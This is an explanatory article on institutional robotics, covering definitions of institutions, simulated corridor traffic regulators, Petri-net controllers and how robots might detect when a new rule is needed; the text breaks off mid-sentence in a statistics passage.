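# Can robots create their own social institutions? How new rules could arise from observed needs

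## What would it mean for robots to create an institution?

Robots carry items from one room to another through a corridor, then go back for more. The corridor is too narrow for two robots to pass, so when a loaded robot meets an empty one coming the other way, both stop, the robots behind them close up, and nothing moves. One jam is bad luck, but if jams keep happening, the group lacks a rule about who goes first or somebody to direct the traffic. People in the same position would soon introduce one or the other.

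At present, a designer usually has to write the rule for the robots, after either foreseeing a traffic jam or watching one happen. Silva, Pereira and Lima (2015), in *Institutional Robotics*, describe an approach of the same name that coordinates groups of robots with devices modelled on human institutions. They wanted to give robots "tools that will enable them to autonomously create institutions out of need", such as traffic controllers that appear after the robots have seen repeated jams in narrow corridors. They left this for future work. In the system they had built, the designer wrote every institution and the robots only decided when to run one, which the researchers themselves counted as a loss of autonomy.

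### What counts as an institution

Social scientists have no single accepted definition of an institution, and even the corridor qualifies under some definitions but not others. A broad definition suits robots best. It defines an institution as a lasting, shared set of rules, roles or physical arrangements that organizes how the members of a group deal with one another. This excludes a truce between two robots that happen to meet, because it doesn't last, and a robot's private habit, because it isn't shared.

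The term "institution" goes with three narrower ones: norm, convention and institutional role. A norm is a rule about what an agent (a robot, a program or a person) must, may or must not do in a given situation, and the agent is able to break it. "Do not enter while another robot is coming towards you" is a norm. A locked gate is not a norm, because it makes entry impossible, though it may well be part of an institution. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which each agent follows because it expects the others to. For example, in a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass, empty robots could back out for loaded ones, or the other way round. Either arrangement clears the corridor if both robots use the same one. An institutional role is a function that a robot can perform only because the others recognise it. For example, a robot that parks at the mouth of the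 corridor and transmits "stop" is a traffic regulator only if the others stop.

In *Institutions*, the economist Douglass North (1991) defined institutions broadly, as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction", and included customs and taboos as well as constitutions and laws. In his Nobel lecture, he also listed conventions and added enforcement. Taken literally, the word "humanly" excludes anything a robot devises. Without that word, the definition covers nearly everything of interest in the corridor, including the designer's written rule, an unwritten practice of yielding to loaded robots, and a penalty for barging in.

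Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared natural resources, defined institutions more strictly. In *From Bio-Inspired to Institutional-Inspired Collective Robotics*, a survey of institutional economics for roboticists, Silva (2010) quotes her definition of institutions as sets of working rules, which are the rules "actually used, monitored, and enforced" when people choose what to do. A priority rule stored in every robot's memory is not a working rule if half the robots ignore it. Finding an institution in Ostrom's sense therefore requires watching how the robots behave in the corridor, because reading their program is not enough. Read strictly, her definition also excludes a rule that every robot obeys but none monitors.

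The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in a 1969 book. In this tradition, a convention is a regularity that a group widely observes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) points out that not every such regularity is a convention. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention and sleeping is not, because a convention has alternatives and depends on what people expect. On David Hume's older account, which strongly influenced Lewis, each participant believes that the others conform and therefore has a motive to conform too. "Loaded robots first" would count as a convention on this account even without a written rule, and it would need little enforcement through penalties, because a robot that breaks it mostly gets itself stuck.

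The philosopher John Searle would not call "loaded robots first" an institution. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) describes institutions as systems for creating and maintaining status functions, which a person or thing performs only because a group accepts that it has a certain status. A twenty-dollar bill buys things because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. The status brings rights and duties, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. Driving on the right does not create rights and duties in the way that property does, so Searle denies that it is an institution in the sense that money and marriage are. The same reasoning applies to "loaded robots first". A traffic regulator could be an institution, because this robot (X) counts as the regulator (Y) at this entrance (C), which fits Searle's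 general formula "X counts as Y in context C".

A robot may not be able to treat another robot as anything of the kind. Searle imagined a dog that has learned to fetch dollar bills in return for food. He argued that the dog is not buying the food, because it cannot represent to itself that whoever holds the bill has a right to buy. A robot that halts on receiving "stop" seems much like this dog. Silva, Pereira and Lima conceded that their robots probably lacked genuine collective intentions, but suggested that such capacities come in degrees. They pointed to the honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to a particular place although no bee knows what the dance is about. Philosophers also disagree about how much institutions depend on language. Hindriks (2013), in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World*, takes institutions to be normative structures that a group collectively accepts,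 and argues that Searle overestimates the role of language in them. These questions matter a great deal for any claim that the robots have obligations to one another, but much less for clearing the corridor.

Roboticists needed a definition they could build from. In *Institutional Environments*, Silva, Ventura and Lima (2008) proposed that institutions are "cumulative sets of persistent artificial modifications" to the environment, or to the internal mechanisms of some of the agents, that somebody thinks useful to the collective order. The 2015 paper kept this wording and explained its terms. "Persistent" excludes accidents. "Cumulative" excludes ad hoc measures, such as breaking people's legs to enforce a ban on running away. The broken legs last for a while, but no society builds on them. "Artificial" means that the agents, their predecessors or their designers can make the change.

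This is the broadest of the five accounts. It covers the priority rule, the regulator and even plain objects. Silva and Lima (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Institutional Robotics*, give the example of a wall between two buildings, which amounts to a ban on visiting the neighbours as long as the robots cannot climb. If the robots later become able to climb, the group may want a regulation to replace the wall. But the definition also covers a rule that the designer installed before the robots ever moved, so we can use it to decide whether the corridor has an institution, but not who created it.

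### Three degrees of creation

At a minimum, robots can activate a rule that the designer supplied. The designer writes the regulator's role in full, including where to stand, what to transmit and when to give up the post. The robots detect a jam and switch the role on, as the simulated robots of the 2015 paper did when two of them met head-on. They decide when and where the institution operates and which of them serves as regulator, but its content comes entirely from the designer.

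Robots do more when they settle on one of several options that the designer listed. In the corridor, the options might be to let loaded robots go first, let empty robots go first, or take turns in batches. Silva and Lima describe a simulation of this kind by Castro Caldas and Coelho. Isolated agents each choose one of 16 colours, and each is paid a fixed sum multiplied by the number of agents that chose the same colour. After every round, the agents learn how many chose each colour and what it paid. They quickly converge on whichever colour is ahead, establishing a convention that no one dictated.

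A small change to the payoffs can prevent this result. Suppose the colours also differ in a value hidden from the agents, so that colour 16 earns each agent sixteen times as much as colour 1 for the same number of choosers. The group can now settle on a poor colour and stay there. If twenty agents have all settled on colour 1, each earns 20 units, and an agent that moves alone to colour 16 earns only 16. If all twenty moved together, each would earn 320, but even an agent that knew this could not bring it about by itself. Robots in the corridor could get stuck in the same way, changing direction after every robot when batches of five would carry far more, because no robot could improve matters alone. Silva and Lima concluded that groups may need coordination devices that the agents set up deliberately.

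The most demanding task for the robots is composing a rule that nobody listed. In this case, the designer provides only the means to move, sense and signal, and the robots arrive at a rule that the designer may not have thought of. For example, they might go through in batches, with the last robot in each batch carrying a marker and no robot entering from the far end until the marker has arrived there.

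Choosing a rule and composing one are less distinct than they seem. A designer who gives robots a language for writing rules has, in a sense, already listed every rule that the language can express. If a robot at the entrance can tell four situations apart and may either go or wait in each, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and picking one is no different from picking a colour. With twenty yes-or-no observations, the robot can tell apart over a million situations, so there are more than 2 to the power of a million possible rules, and no designer has read through them all. Any claim that robots invented a rule should therefore be judged by how many rules were possible and whether the designer could have checked them one by one.

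The 2015 goal seems to require composition, since it uses the word "create", though this is not entirely clear. On a more modest reading, robots would count jams and then switch on a traffic controller that somebody had written for them, which is activation with a better trigger. But the robots in that paper already took up a ready-made role after a conflict, so a goal for the future has to go further than that.

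### From a jam to a lasting rule

A group that can compose rules must still notice a need, find a rule for it, spread the rule, keep it, and revise or drop it when circumstances change. Silva and Lima, and then Silva, Ventura and Lima, outlined most of these abilities before anyone had tried to build them into robots.

Noticing the need for a rule is hard because no single robot sees the problem. Each one registers only that something blocked its way. Someone has to pool the reports, see that the blockages recur, and rule out other causes, such as a box that has fallen across the entrance. Silva treats this as the start of self-organisation in the demanding sense, in which agents recognise that they need to coordinate, analyse the situation and craft better rules for it. Silva and colleagues wanted the robots' control system to have a store of information about collective phenomena that no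 agent had planned.

To find a rule, the robots need a way to try out candidates without disrupting their work. Silva and Lima call this "institutional imagination". Robots would conceive alternative institutions as thought experiments and submit the promising ones to whatever decision procedure the group uses.

Suppose instead that one robot learns, by trial and error, to wait ten seconds before entering the corridor, and so gets stuck less often. The corridor still has no institution. The other robots do not know about the habit, so they cannot plan around it, and a robot queuing behind just loses ten seconds. The habit also disappears when the robot that learned it leaves for repair. Even if every robot learned the same habit separately, two that reached opposite ends at the same moment would both wait ten seconds and then both drive in, because neither knows what the other will do. According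 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge*, Hume held that coordinated activity requires all the agents to know what behaviour to expect from each other.

A second reason comes from the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, whom Silva quotes at length. Hodgson argues that institutions are systems of rules rather than patterns of behaviour, since the British monarchy still exists when the whole royal family is asleep. Habits still help form institutions, and he treats persistent shared habits as the basis of custom. His point suggests a practical test for the corridor, which is to switch all the robots off for a night, replace half of them, and see whether the newcomers give way to the same robots in the morning.

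The rule therefore has to spread beyond a few neighbours to robots in both rooms, including those that were never in a jam, and each robot has to be able to count on the others having it. If half the robots follow "loaded first" and half follow "empty first", mixed at random, then both robots try to go in a quarter of head-on meetings and both back out in another quarter, so only half the meetings go smoothly.

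A rule is easy to keep when breaking it hurts the rule-breaker, but that will not always be the case in the corridor. A robot that slips past a "stop" signal while the other side is waiting gets through sooner. Silva and Lima illustrate this kind of temptation with a game. Each player puts money in an envelope and announces how much. The organiser multiplies the total and shares it out in proportion to the announcements. Players soon announce the maximum and put in almost nothing, which leaves hardly any money to share. Silva and Lima suggest fines and reputation as remedies, and Silva and colleagues add rewards for those who comply. The rule also has to outlast the robots that made it. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* judges institutions for managing shared resources partly by their permanence across generations, and a generation of robots may last only until the next delivery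 of new machines.

Suppose someone then widens the corridor so that two robots can pass. The regulators now hold up traffic for no reason. Silva and colleagues call norms that outlive their purpose "mental leftovers", and robots that can make rules but not repeal them will accumulate these. To change a rule in an orderly way, the group needs further rules about who may change what. Silva takes from Ostrom a distinction between operational rules, which govern day-to-day action, collective-choice rules for changing the operational rules, and constitutional rules for changing the collective-choice rules. Silva and Lima also allow an institution to change without such a procedure. It can drift through small modifications that some robots start and no others oppose, and it can fade away once no robot is linked to it any more. They would still have the robots remember it, so that the group can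 bring the old rule back if crates stacked along the wall later narrow the corridor again.

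## What have robots with institutions done so far?

Porfírio Silva, a philosopher in Lisbon, first used the term "institutional robotics" in a 2004 article in Portuguese, according to *First appearance of the concept in a paper* (2007), a post on his blog. Three years later he and the roboticist Pedro Lima turned it into a research programme. They thought that artificial intelligence had neglected the agent's body, then the world around it, then the other agents. Robot teams had partly corrected this, but their social surroundings were still very poor. Designers often gave each robot a few rules for reacting to its neighbours and relied on useful group behaviour to emerge. Silva and Lima wanted to add coordination devices that the agents set up on purpose, as people set up laws and organisations.

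Silva and Lima also explain on the programme's web page that the robots would have to recognise the rules, signs and social roles that humans recognise, because they would one day work among people with no special training.

Roboticists had already borrowed from economics to build market-based systems, in which robots bid for tasks in auctions and each tries to maximise its own profit. Silva and Lima turned instead to institutional economics, a rival to the mainstream theory behind those auctions. In *Formalization, Implementation, and Modeling of Institutional Controllers for Distributed Robotic Systems*, Pereira, Silva and colleagues summarise the ideas they took from it: institutions are the key element of any economy, the economy keeps evolving, and people do not constantly calculate their own advantage. This description fits robots fairly well when they have little processing power and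 can sense only their immediate surroundings.

Silva, Pereira and Lima (2015) supported the choice with economists' experiments on "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that make random bids and offers subject to simple constraints, such as never selling below cost. They trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and the market gives priority to the highest bids and the lowest asking prices. The results are still efficient, which suggests that much of the efficiency comes from the market's rules rather than from clever traders. This is encouraging for anyone who builds simple robots, but someone had to design the auction, and people designed the institutions in every robot experiment described below.

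### The roundabout

The group chose traffic for its first test. Silva described the plan in *The roundabout case study* (2009), another post on his blog. Small wheeled robots called e-pucks would drive around several roundabouts joined by streets. They would have to deal with traffic signs, basic road rules and police robots while competing at a task such as collecting energy.

A roundabout appealed to the researchers because it combines a physical object with a rule. The central island forces drivers to turn, but only a rule determines which way, and that rule differs between countries. The robots could also decide that they would gain more by breaking the rules. The experiment was meant to show what happens when "conformist" and "non-conformist" robots share the same streets.

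It is unclear how far this got. The 2009 post shows robots avoiding obstacles and following walls, and recounts how one e-puck got stuck on a small bump until another accidentally flattened it while driving past. The programme's web page still describes the study as ongoing and gives no results on rule-breaking. The experiment the group completed was simpler, and its robots could not disobey.

### The corridor experiment

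This experiment used the corridor between two rooms described in the previous section. The robots were again e-pucks, which are 7 cm across, but this time they were simulated in Webots, which models their sensors and movements in three dimensions. They picked up imaginary items in the left room and delivered them to the right one. Pereira, Silva and colleagues describe the procedure in detail in *Social-Aware Coordination of Multi-Robot Systems Based on Institutions*.

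At the start, every robot is a transporter. It finds a wall and follows it, keeping it on its right. The walls are yellow in the left room, green in the right room and blue in the corridor, so the robot can tell where it is with its camera. Nobody directs the traffic, and robots enter the corridor from both ends.

Eventually, two robots meet head-on. Each contacts a central program and reports which room it came from. Silva and colleagues describe this program as a workstation that keeps track of the regulators. If a room has no regulator, the program instructs the robot from that room to become one. The robot must then back out and park beside the entrance.

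A newly appointed regulator often can't get out because other robots have followed it in. Suppose robot A has just become a regulator and meets robot B on its way out. Robot B contacts the central program, which cancels A's appointment and appoints B instead. A then turns round and goes back to carrying items. If robot C is behind B, the same thing happens again, and so on until the job reaches the last robot in the line, which has a clear way out. The researchers call this "role propagation", and it works because any robot can do the job.

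Once a regulator stands at each entrance, the central program sets one to let robots in and the other to hold them back. The second regulator keeps sending "stop" by infrared, which reaches about 15 cm. A robot that receives the message halts and repeats it for the robots behind, so a queue forms. After a fixed time, both regulators stop traffic and the corridor empties. Then the direction changes, the regulator on the waiting side sends "go", and the message passes down the queue. After a set number of changes, both regulators return to carrying items. The corridor then has no traffic control until the next head-on meeting.

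The researchers compared this arrangement with a controller from swarm robotics, in which robots follow simple rules, use only local information and have no coordinator. When two of these robots meet in the corridor, each waits for a time proportional to how long it has been inside. The robot whose time runs out first turns back, and the other drives on. The robot that has been in the corridor longer therefore tends to get through.

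Silva and colleagues simulated groups of 7, 15 and 20 robots in corridors of 50, 100 and 200 cm. They ran each of the nine combinations 30 times with each controller, for a total of 540 runs of 15 minutes each. They scored each run by the number of items delivered.

With seven robots, the swarm controller delivered more than the controller with regulators at every corridor length. The two regulators made up 29% of the group and carried nothing. The small swarm also had less need for regulators, because its robots sorted themselves into a line when most of them first met in the corridor, and they rarely met head-on after that.

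Larger groups did better with regulators. In the 100 cm corridor, going from 7 to 15 robots raised deliveries much more under the institutional controller than under the swarm controller. In groups of 20 robots, only 10% of them regulators, the two controllers delivered about the same in the shortest corridor, and the institutional controller delivered more in the two longer ones. Its results also varied less from run to run.

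The comparison gave the regulated robots a bigger advantage than it might seem. Pereira and colleagues did not try to optimise the swarm controller, and they acknowledged that a version with some basic local communication might do better. The regulated robots could send messages and had a central program that kept their two regulators synchronised. The researchers say they could have done this without a central program, but they didn't test such a version.

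The swarm robots also had an institution under the broad definition in the previous section, because they all followed a lasting, shared rule about who gives way to whom. So the experiment compares a role that takes many resources with a priority rule that takes few. It does not show what happens to robots with no rule at all, and the designer supplied the rule in both cases.

### A controller made of places and tokens

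The first corridor robots ran on a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The group wanted a more modular design, so that a robot could gain, lose or exchange an institution without anyone rewriting the rest of its program. They chose Petri nets, diagrams engineers use to describe processes that run in parallel.

A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Tokens sit in the places, and their positions show the current state of the system. A transition can fire only if there is a token in every place with an arrow leading into it. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that its outgoing arrows lead to. In symbols, if place *p* holds *x*(*p*) tokens and transition *t* fires, the new number is

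*x*′(*p*) = *x*(*p*) − *w*(*p*,*t*) + *w*(*t*,*p*),

where *w*(*p*,*t*) is 1 if an arrow leads from the place to the transition and 0 if not, and *w*(*t*,*p*) does the same for the opposite direction.

Pereira and colleagues made such a net drive a robot by attaching an action to each place and a condition to each transition. The robot performs the action of any place that holds a token, and checks the conditions against its sensor readings. A simple net might have one place for "drive forward" and another for "avoid". The token moves from the first to the second when the sensors detect an obstacle, and moves back when the manoeuvre is over.

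In this system, an institution has four parts: a Petri net that contains the behaviour, a condition for starting it, a condition for ending it, and an operator that determines what else the robot may do while the institution is active. The operator can allow everything, block the robot's individual behaviour, block its other institutions, or block both. Individual behaviour here means what the robot does with its surroundings for its own purposes, as opposed to its dealings with other robots.

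The initial design used a richer set of operators, borrowed from Crawford and Ostrom, for marking actions as permitted, obligatory or forbidden. With these operators, rules have to refer to one another. "Drive on the right" needs an exception for Britain, so anyone who adds the British road code must also edit the first rule. With the four simpler settings, no institution refers to another by name, so a designer can add or remove one without changing the others.

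The corridor needs one individual behaviour and two institutions:

| Behaviour | Starts when | Ends when | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying items (individual) | Runs by default | Pauses when an institution blocks it | Nothing |
| Regulating traffic (institution) | The robot detects a conflict in the corridor | The time limit expires | Everything else |
| Obeying the regulator (institution) | A "stop" message arrives | A "go" message arrives | Carrying items |

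When a robot is carrying an item to the right room, one token in the upper layer of its controller marks "carrying" as active and another marks "obeying" as idle. If it comes within 15 cm of a regulator and receives "stop", the start condition for obeying becomes true. The transition fires, and the tokens move to "carrying, idle" and "obeying, active". The robot halts and repeats the message. When "go" arrives, the tokens move back and the robot continues. If it meets another robot head-on and becomes a regulator, the same mechanism shuts down both carrying and obeying until its term ends. Nothing in the specification would make a robot that missed "go" move again.

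The regulator would be useless without the second institution, the piece of code that makes the other robots stop.

Silva and colleagues report that traffic in the corridor task looked the same under the Petri-net controller as under the state machine, though they made no numerical comparison. The advantage of the Petri-net controller was that a group could, in principle, change an institution during operation and send the new version to every robot. This would work even for robots with different hardware, since each would carry out the named actions in its own way.

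Pereira and colleagues did run the controller on physical robots, but for a different task. They put 20 and then 40 e-pucks in an arena three metres square for half an hour, and the robots had to stay within radio contact of one another. One institution made a robot turn round when it lost a connection and had fewer than a set number left, and the other made it turn in a random direction once it had reconnected. The swarm stayed connected about as well as the simulations predicted. With 40 robots, it drifted across the arena at twice the predicted rate, possibly because real e-pucks have translucent bodies and kept bumping into each other. These tests show that the controller can work with noisy radios and cheap sensors, but they are little evidence about social life, since the robots had no roles to fill and no conflicting interests.

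### What the designer supplied and what the robots decided

Silva and colleagues acknowledged that the designer wrote or chose every behaviour, start and end condition, and blocking operator. The robots chose only which institution to run at a given moment, using their own sensor readings and memory.

In the corridor, that choice was narrow. The designer decided that a head-on meeting counted as a conflict and that a pair of regulators would resolve it. The designer also fixed where the regulators stood, what they transmitted, how long each direction stayed open and when they stepped down. The robots detected the meeting, reported where they had come from, and responded to "stop" and "go". The central program kept the list of vacancies, made the appointments and timed the changes of direction. About all that was left open was which robots would serve and when. A single meeting triggered the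 role, so the robots did not have to remember earlier jams or notice that they kept happening.

The robots could not disobey either. A corridor robot that received "stop" always stopped, so the rule was more like a physical barrier than a norm. Silva and colleagues suggested that later versions could attach probabilities to institutions, so that a robot would sometimes ignore one. This would have allowed non-conformists again, as in the roundabout.

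### A fee for the assembler

A further experiment, in the 2015 paper, gave the robots a reason to disagree. Fifty simulated robots collected different types of components and took them to a site for assembly into finished pieces. Moving used energy. A robot regained some for each component it delivered, and when a piece was completed, all the robots that had contributed to it shared a reward of further energy. A robot whose energy fell below zero stopped working.

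The robots could hand over a component in several ways, and the one with the highest immediate payment did not always help the component progress. The researchers gave some robots a high discount rate, so these robots attached little value to later rewards and in practice considered only the immediate payment. The other robots weighed both immediate payment and later rewards.

How heavily a robot discounts future rewards can change which task it chooses. Suppose one delivery earns it 4 units of reward now, while another earns 1 unit now and 10 more after twenty steps. If the robot discounts future rewards by 1% per step, the second delivery is worth 1 + 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 9.2 units, and it chooses that one. If it discounts them by 20% per step, the second delivery is worth 1 + 10 × 0.8²⁰, or about 1.1 units, and it chooses the first.

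In the decentralised version, each robot decided for itself how to deliver, and the researchers varied the share of short-sighted robots from 0 to 100%. In the institutional version, one robot acted as assembler. The others brought it their components, and it put them together and distributed the rewards. Any robot could fill the role, but the service carried a fee of 0, 50 or 90% of the collective rewards. The researchers ran both approaches 100 times and measured sustainability, defined as the average share of the experiment that robots spent in working order.

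Without an assembler, sustainability stayed at its maximum until about 60% of the robots were short-sighted, then fell as their share grew. With an assembler, the mix of robots made no difference. The group could sustain itself at the lower fees even if every robot was short-sighted, but a 90% fee made the system unsustainable.

Silva and colleagues concluded that an institution can sometimes turn an unsustainable system into a sustainable one. This was true in their simulation, where the mix of robots stopped mattering because the assembler took over the decision on which they differed. But the short-sighted robots stopped grabbing the best immediate reward because they no longer had the opportunity, not because they had learned restraint or agreed to a rule against it.

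The researchers also made the assembler honest and set its fee. A group that creates its own institutions would have to find out that a 50% fee is bearable and a 90% fee is ruinous, and have a way to refuse the higher one. A group with few short-sighted robots wouldn't need an assembler to keep its members running, but the robots in the experiment had no way to work out which kind of group they were in.

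### Teaching robots human norms

The group then planned to put robots in the children's ward of a cancer hospital to play with patients and help with lessons. Pereira and colleagues gave an example of the norms they had in mind. Two robots come to a bedroom to take a child to the play area, but a member of staff is examining another child in the same room. The robots should stay outside and signal to the first child to come out. Their response to an order should also depend on who gives it. If a doctor tells one robot to go away, all of them might withdraw to a safe place, but if a child says it, that robot should just leave the immediate area.

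These are institutions in the full social sense, but the hospital already has them, so the robot has to recognise them, interpret their rules and fit in rather than invent new ones.

In *An Institutional Robotics Approach to the Design of Socially Aware Multi-Robot Behaviors*, Wasik, Martinoli and Lima simulated teams of robots that moved in formation near people. When a robot recognised a social situation, such as a group of people who needed a guide, it activated the institution designed for it. Wasik and colleagues included rewards and sanctions in their definition of an institution and proposed that robots could gradually revise the rules from experience. They also remarked that robots, as artificial agents, have no motive to break rules. That is true of robots built to comply, but the planners of the roundabout had expected robots to break rules whenever doing so benefited them.

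In a later study, *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies*, Wasik, Tomic and colleagues moved to real robots and real people. One robot led visitors down a corridor while a second accompanied them, and a third then described objects in the room at the end. The accompanying robot had to follow norms written in ordinary language, such as keeping a comfortable distance. The researchers translated each norm into settings for the robot's movements. A comfortable distance meant at least 1.6 metres from an adult and at least 2.2 metres from a child. If a visitor stopped following, another norm required the robot to encourage them to return, which it did by approaching to about one metre away.

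The researchers ran 30 experiments. In 20 of them, 40 participants walked in pairs and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. On average, the robot kept the required distance, but it held its place in the formation for only about five seconds before falling behind, apparently because the researchers had limited its speed for safety.

Participants did not notice that one of the three robots was following social norms. They found that robot the least natural and least understandable, even though it was the only one that explicitly acted on social rules. Telling half the participants beforehand what the robots would do did not significantly change how they perceived the robots. Wasik and colleagues concluded that designers should always check norms against what users expect in the particular situation. The same applies to rules that robots invent, because if people can misread a robot that follows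 human customs, the robots' own rules are unlikely to be obvious to bystanders.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, gave the robot more to learn. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Such an agent may reach its goal in an unacceptable way, such as taking milk from a shop without paying. The researchers therefore wrote down the shop's norms, for example that a buyer must pay with cash, and had a program check the agent's behaviour against them. At any moment, each norm is fulfilled, violated or neither, and the program rewards or penalises the agent when this status changes.

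Because the norms refer to "buyers" and "goods" rather than to particular robots and cartons, the same norms can be used in another shop. In experiments by Tomic and colleagues, agents learned behaviour that complied with the norms and applied it in new settings. People, rather than the agents, chose the norms.

### The goal since 2015

No published experiment up to October 2026 is known to have met the 2015 goal by showing robots that notice a recurring problem and then create an institution to deal with it. The latest items on the programme's web page are Alicja Wasik's 2020 doctoral thesis on mixed societies of humans and robots and a May 2020 workshop marking ten years of the field. Other groups may have continued the work under different names.

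An earlier thesis, *Advancing Social Interactions Among Robots* (Pereira, 2013), may have come closer. It returned to the corridor, let its length change, and studied how to combine estimates of the new length with a collective decision. In the original experiment, how long the regulators kept each direction open depended on the corridor's length, so robots that could agree on the length could adjust the timing themselves. They would be adapting an institution to new conditions, which the ordinary corridor robots could not do, but the designer would still have supplied the regulators and their signals.

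Silva and colleagues suggested that a group of robots might go further by trying rules more or less at random, keeping those that worked, and eventually following them without further experiment. They called this step "certainly hard to implement" but essential. To learn this way, the robots would need some measure of how badly things were going, but the corridor robots detected only that another robot was in the way.

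## How could robots tell that a rule is needed?

A group of robots needs a new rule only if its jams keep happening, something the robots do is causing them, and the rule would do less harm than the jams. No sensor measures these conditions, so the robots, or a program that collects their reports, would have to detect each jam, store it with its circumstances, recognise when it recurs, look for a cause, and weigh a rule's drawbacks against its benefits. The designer makes choices at every stage, and the choice of what counts as a conflict affects all the others.

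### Defining a jam

Robots can detect trouble by touch. In *Collective clog control*, Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018) built robots that dug at the end of a narrow tunnel and used push switches on their outer shells to detect collisions. Some also used a clock, and turned back if they had not reached the digging site within a set time. The researchers filmed the tunnel and counted a cluster whenever the centres of two or more robots were within a robot length of each other.

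Another option is to measure lost time. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics about models that predict how warehouse robots will move, defines the delay from congestion as

delay = (*t*_total − *t*_free) / *t*_total,

where *t*_total is the robots' actual travel time and *t*_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could drive through one another. If a trip takes 50 seconds and would have taken 40 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. Nobody can observe the 40 seconds while other robots are about, so the system has to estimate them.

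These measures can give different results. Two robots may collide but drive on a second later, while a robot that waits a minute for a regulator's signal is delayed by other robots without any collision. A system that treats all delay as conflict would therefore count the regulator as a source of jams. A system that counts only missed deliveries would overlook an arrangement in which the robots from the left room always wait for those from the right.

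Robots could learn which sensor readings tend to come before a long delay, but they could not learn from those readings that a long delay is bad, or that ten short waits are worse than one long one. The designer has to supply that judgement or a goal from which it follows, such as delivering as many items as possible.

### Remembering jams

When a robot meets a jam in a corridor, it needs to record the time, its direction of travel, whether it was carrying an item, how many robots were nearby, and how the jam ended. Without these details, a list of jams won't help explain why they happen. The robot also needs to record crossings that went smoothly, because three jams are a problem in ten crossings but probably not in a thousand.

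To recognise that a jam has recurred, the robot must decide which jams are of the same kind. If it requires every detail to match, it will never count two jams as the same. If it compares only their location, it will count one jam caused by a fallen box with five caused by oncoming robots, and the group may appoint traffic regulators even though a box caused one of the six jams. The designer usually settles this by choosing which details to store and how much weight to give each one. The designer must also decide how quickly old jams should lose their weight, or the robots will keep treating a corridor as a problem after somebody has widened it.

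### Finding a cause that a rule could address

Suppose most jams happen in the afternoon. More robots may be working then, their batteries may be low, or someone may park a trolley by the entrance after lunch. A rule about who goes first would help with crowding but wouldn't move the trolley. Robots could compare the crossings that jammed with those that didn't, but several things often change together, which can hide the cause. They could learn more from a trial in which loaded robots go first during randomly chosen hours, then compare those hours with the rest.

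A correct description of a problem may not work as a rule. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic system whose goal is to avoid collisions. Drivers directly control their speed but not whether they collide, so "do not collide" can't be a norm. If the records show that collisions always happen at very high speed, the system can prohibit speeding instead.

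Dell'Anna and colleagues study records of behaviour already labelled good or bad, depending on whether the system met its goal. The task is to find an obligation or prohibition that every bad record violates and no good record does. They prove that this is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed norm can be checked against the records quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Sometimes no such norm exists. Suppose a robot that stands at the entrance for one time step before driving through causes no trouble, but a robot that stands there for two steps causes a jam. The norms in the study depend only on which situations occur and in what order, which is the same for both robots, so any norm that one robot violates, the other violates too.

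If the robots had stored how long they had been standing, the two records would differ and a norm could distinguish between them. The designer therefore limits which causes robots can find by choosing what they can remember. The labels also depend on the definition of a conflict.

### When would traffic regulators be worth it?

The next step is to compare costs. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

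Let *n* robots share a corridor, and call the number of crossings they would make if nothing ever held them up 1. Without regulation, they lose a share *j* of these crossings to jams and make 1 − *j*. Now let *r* of them become regulators. The rest can make at most 1 − *r*/*n*, and they lose a share *w* of that while waiting for their turn. If regulation prevents every jam, it pays when

(1 − *r*/*n*)(1 − *w*) > 1 − *j*.

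Suppose there are two regulators and waiting takes up 15% of the remaining crossings. With 20 robots, regulation leaves 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the crossings, so it helps only if jams would otherwise prevent more than about 23.5% of them. With seven robots, it leaves 5/7 × 0.85, or about 0.607, and the threshold rises to 39.3%. If jams would prevent 30% of crossings, only the larger group should appoint regulators. This is consistent with the corridor experiment, in which two regulators were too many for seven robots.

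A rule that takes no robot off its job becomes worthwhile at a lower level of jamming. If "loaded robots first" works equally well and also loses 15% of crossings to waiting, then *r* = 0 and the rule is worthwhile for a group of any size that loses more than 15% to jams. Seven robots that lose 30% of their crossings would therefore need a rule but not a regulator. Robots can establish only that a particular remedy would be better than carrying on as before, so they need candidate remedies before they can decide whether a rule is needed.

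The inequality overstates the case for regulation because it leaves out the effort of spreading the rule and checking that robots follow it. The robots also don't know *w* at the start. They can estimate *j* from past jams, but *w* is the waiting that regulators would cause, so they can only guess or simulate it until they have tried regulators. They could measure *w* in a short trial, provided the group can end the trial if it goes badly.

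### How many jams are enough?

Suppose one robot has made ten crossings and lost three of them to jams. Its best estimate of *j* is 30%, but with only ten crossings, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65%, assuming each crossing is an independent trial with the same chance of a jam. That range includes both thresholds, so the robot can't tell whether regulators would help in either group.

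Robots can narrow this interval considerably by pooling their memories. If 20 robots have each made ten crossings and together lost 60 of the 200, the interval is roughly 24 to 37%, which lies just above the threshold of 23.5% for a group of that size. Seven robots with the same record would have lost 21 of 70 crossings. Their interval, roughly 20 to 42%, still includes their threshold of 39.3%, so they would have to keep counting.

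However, this calculation wrongly treats the 200 crossings as independent evidence. A head-on meeting involves at least two robots and often blocks the ones behind them. Suppose the robots always travel in convoys of five, and a jam that stops one stops all five. The group has then made only 40 independent observations, 12 of which were jams, and the interval widens to roughly 17 to 47%. The case for regulators is no longer clear, although no robot has misreported anything.

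Reports usually overlap less than that. Statisticians use a standard approximation: if *N* reports come in groups of *m*, and reports within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

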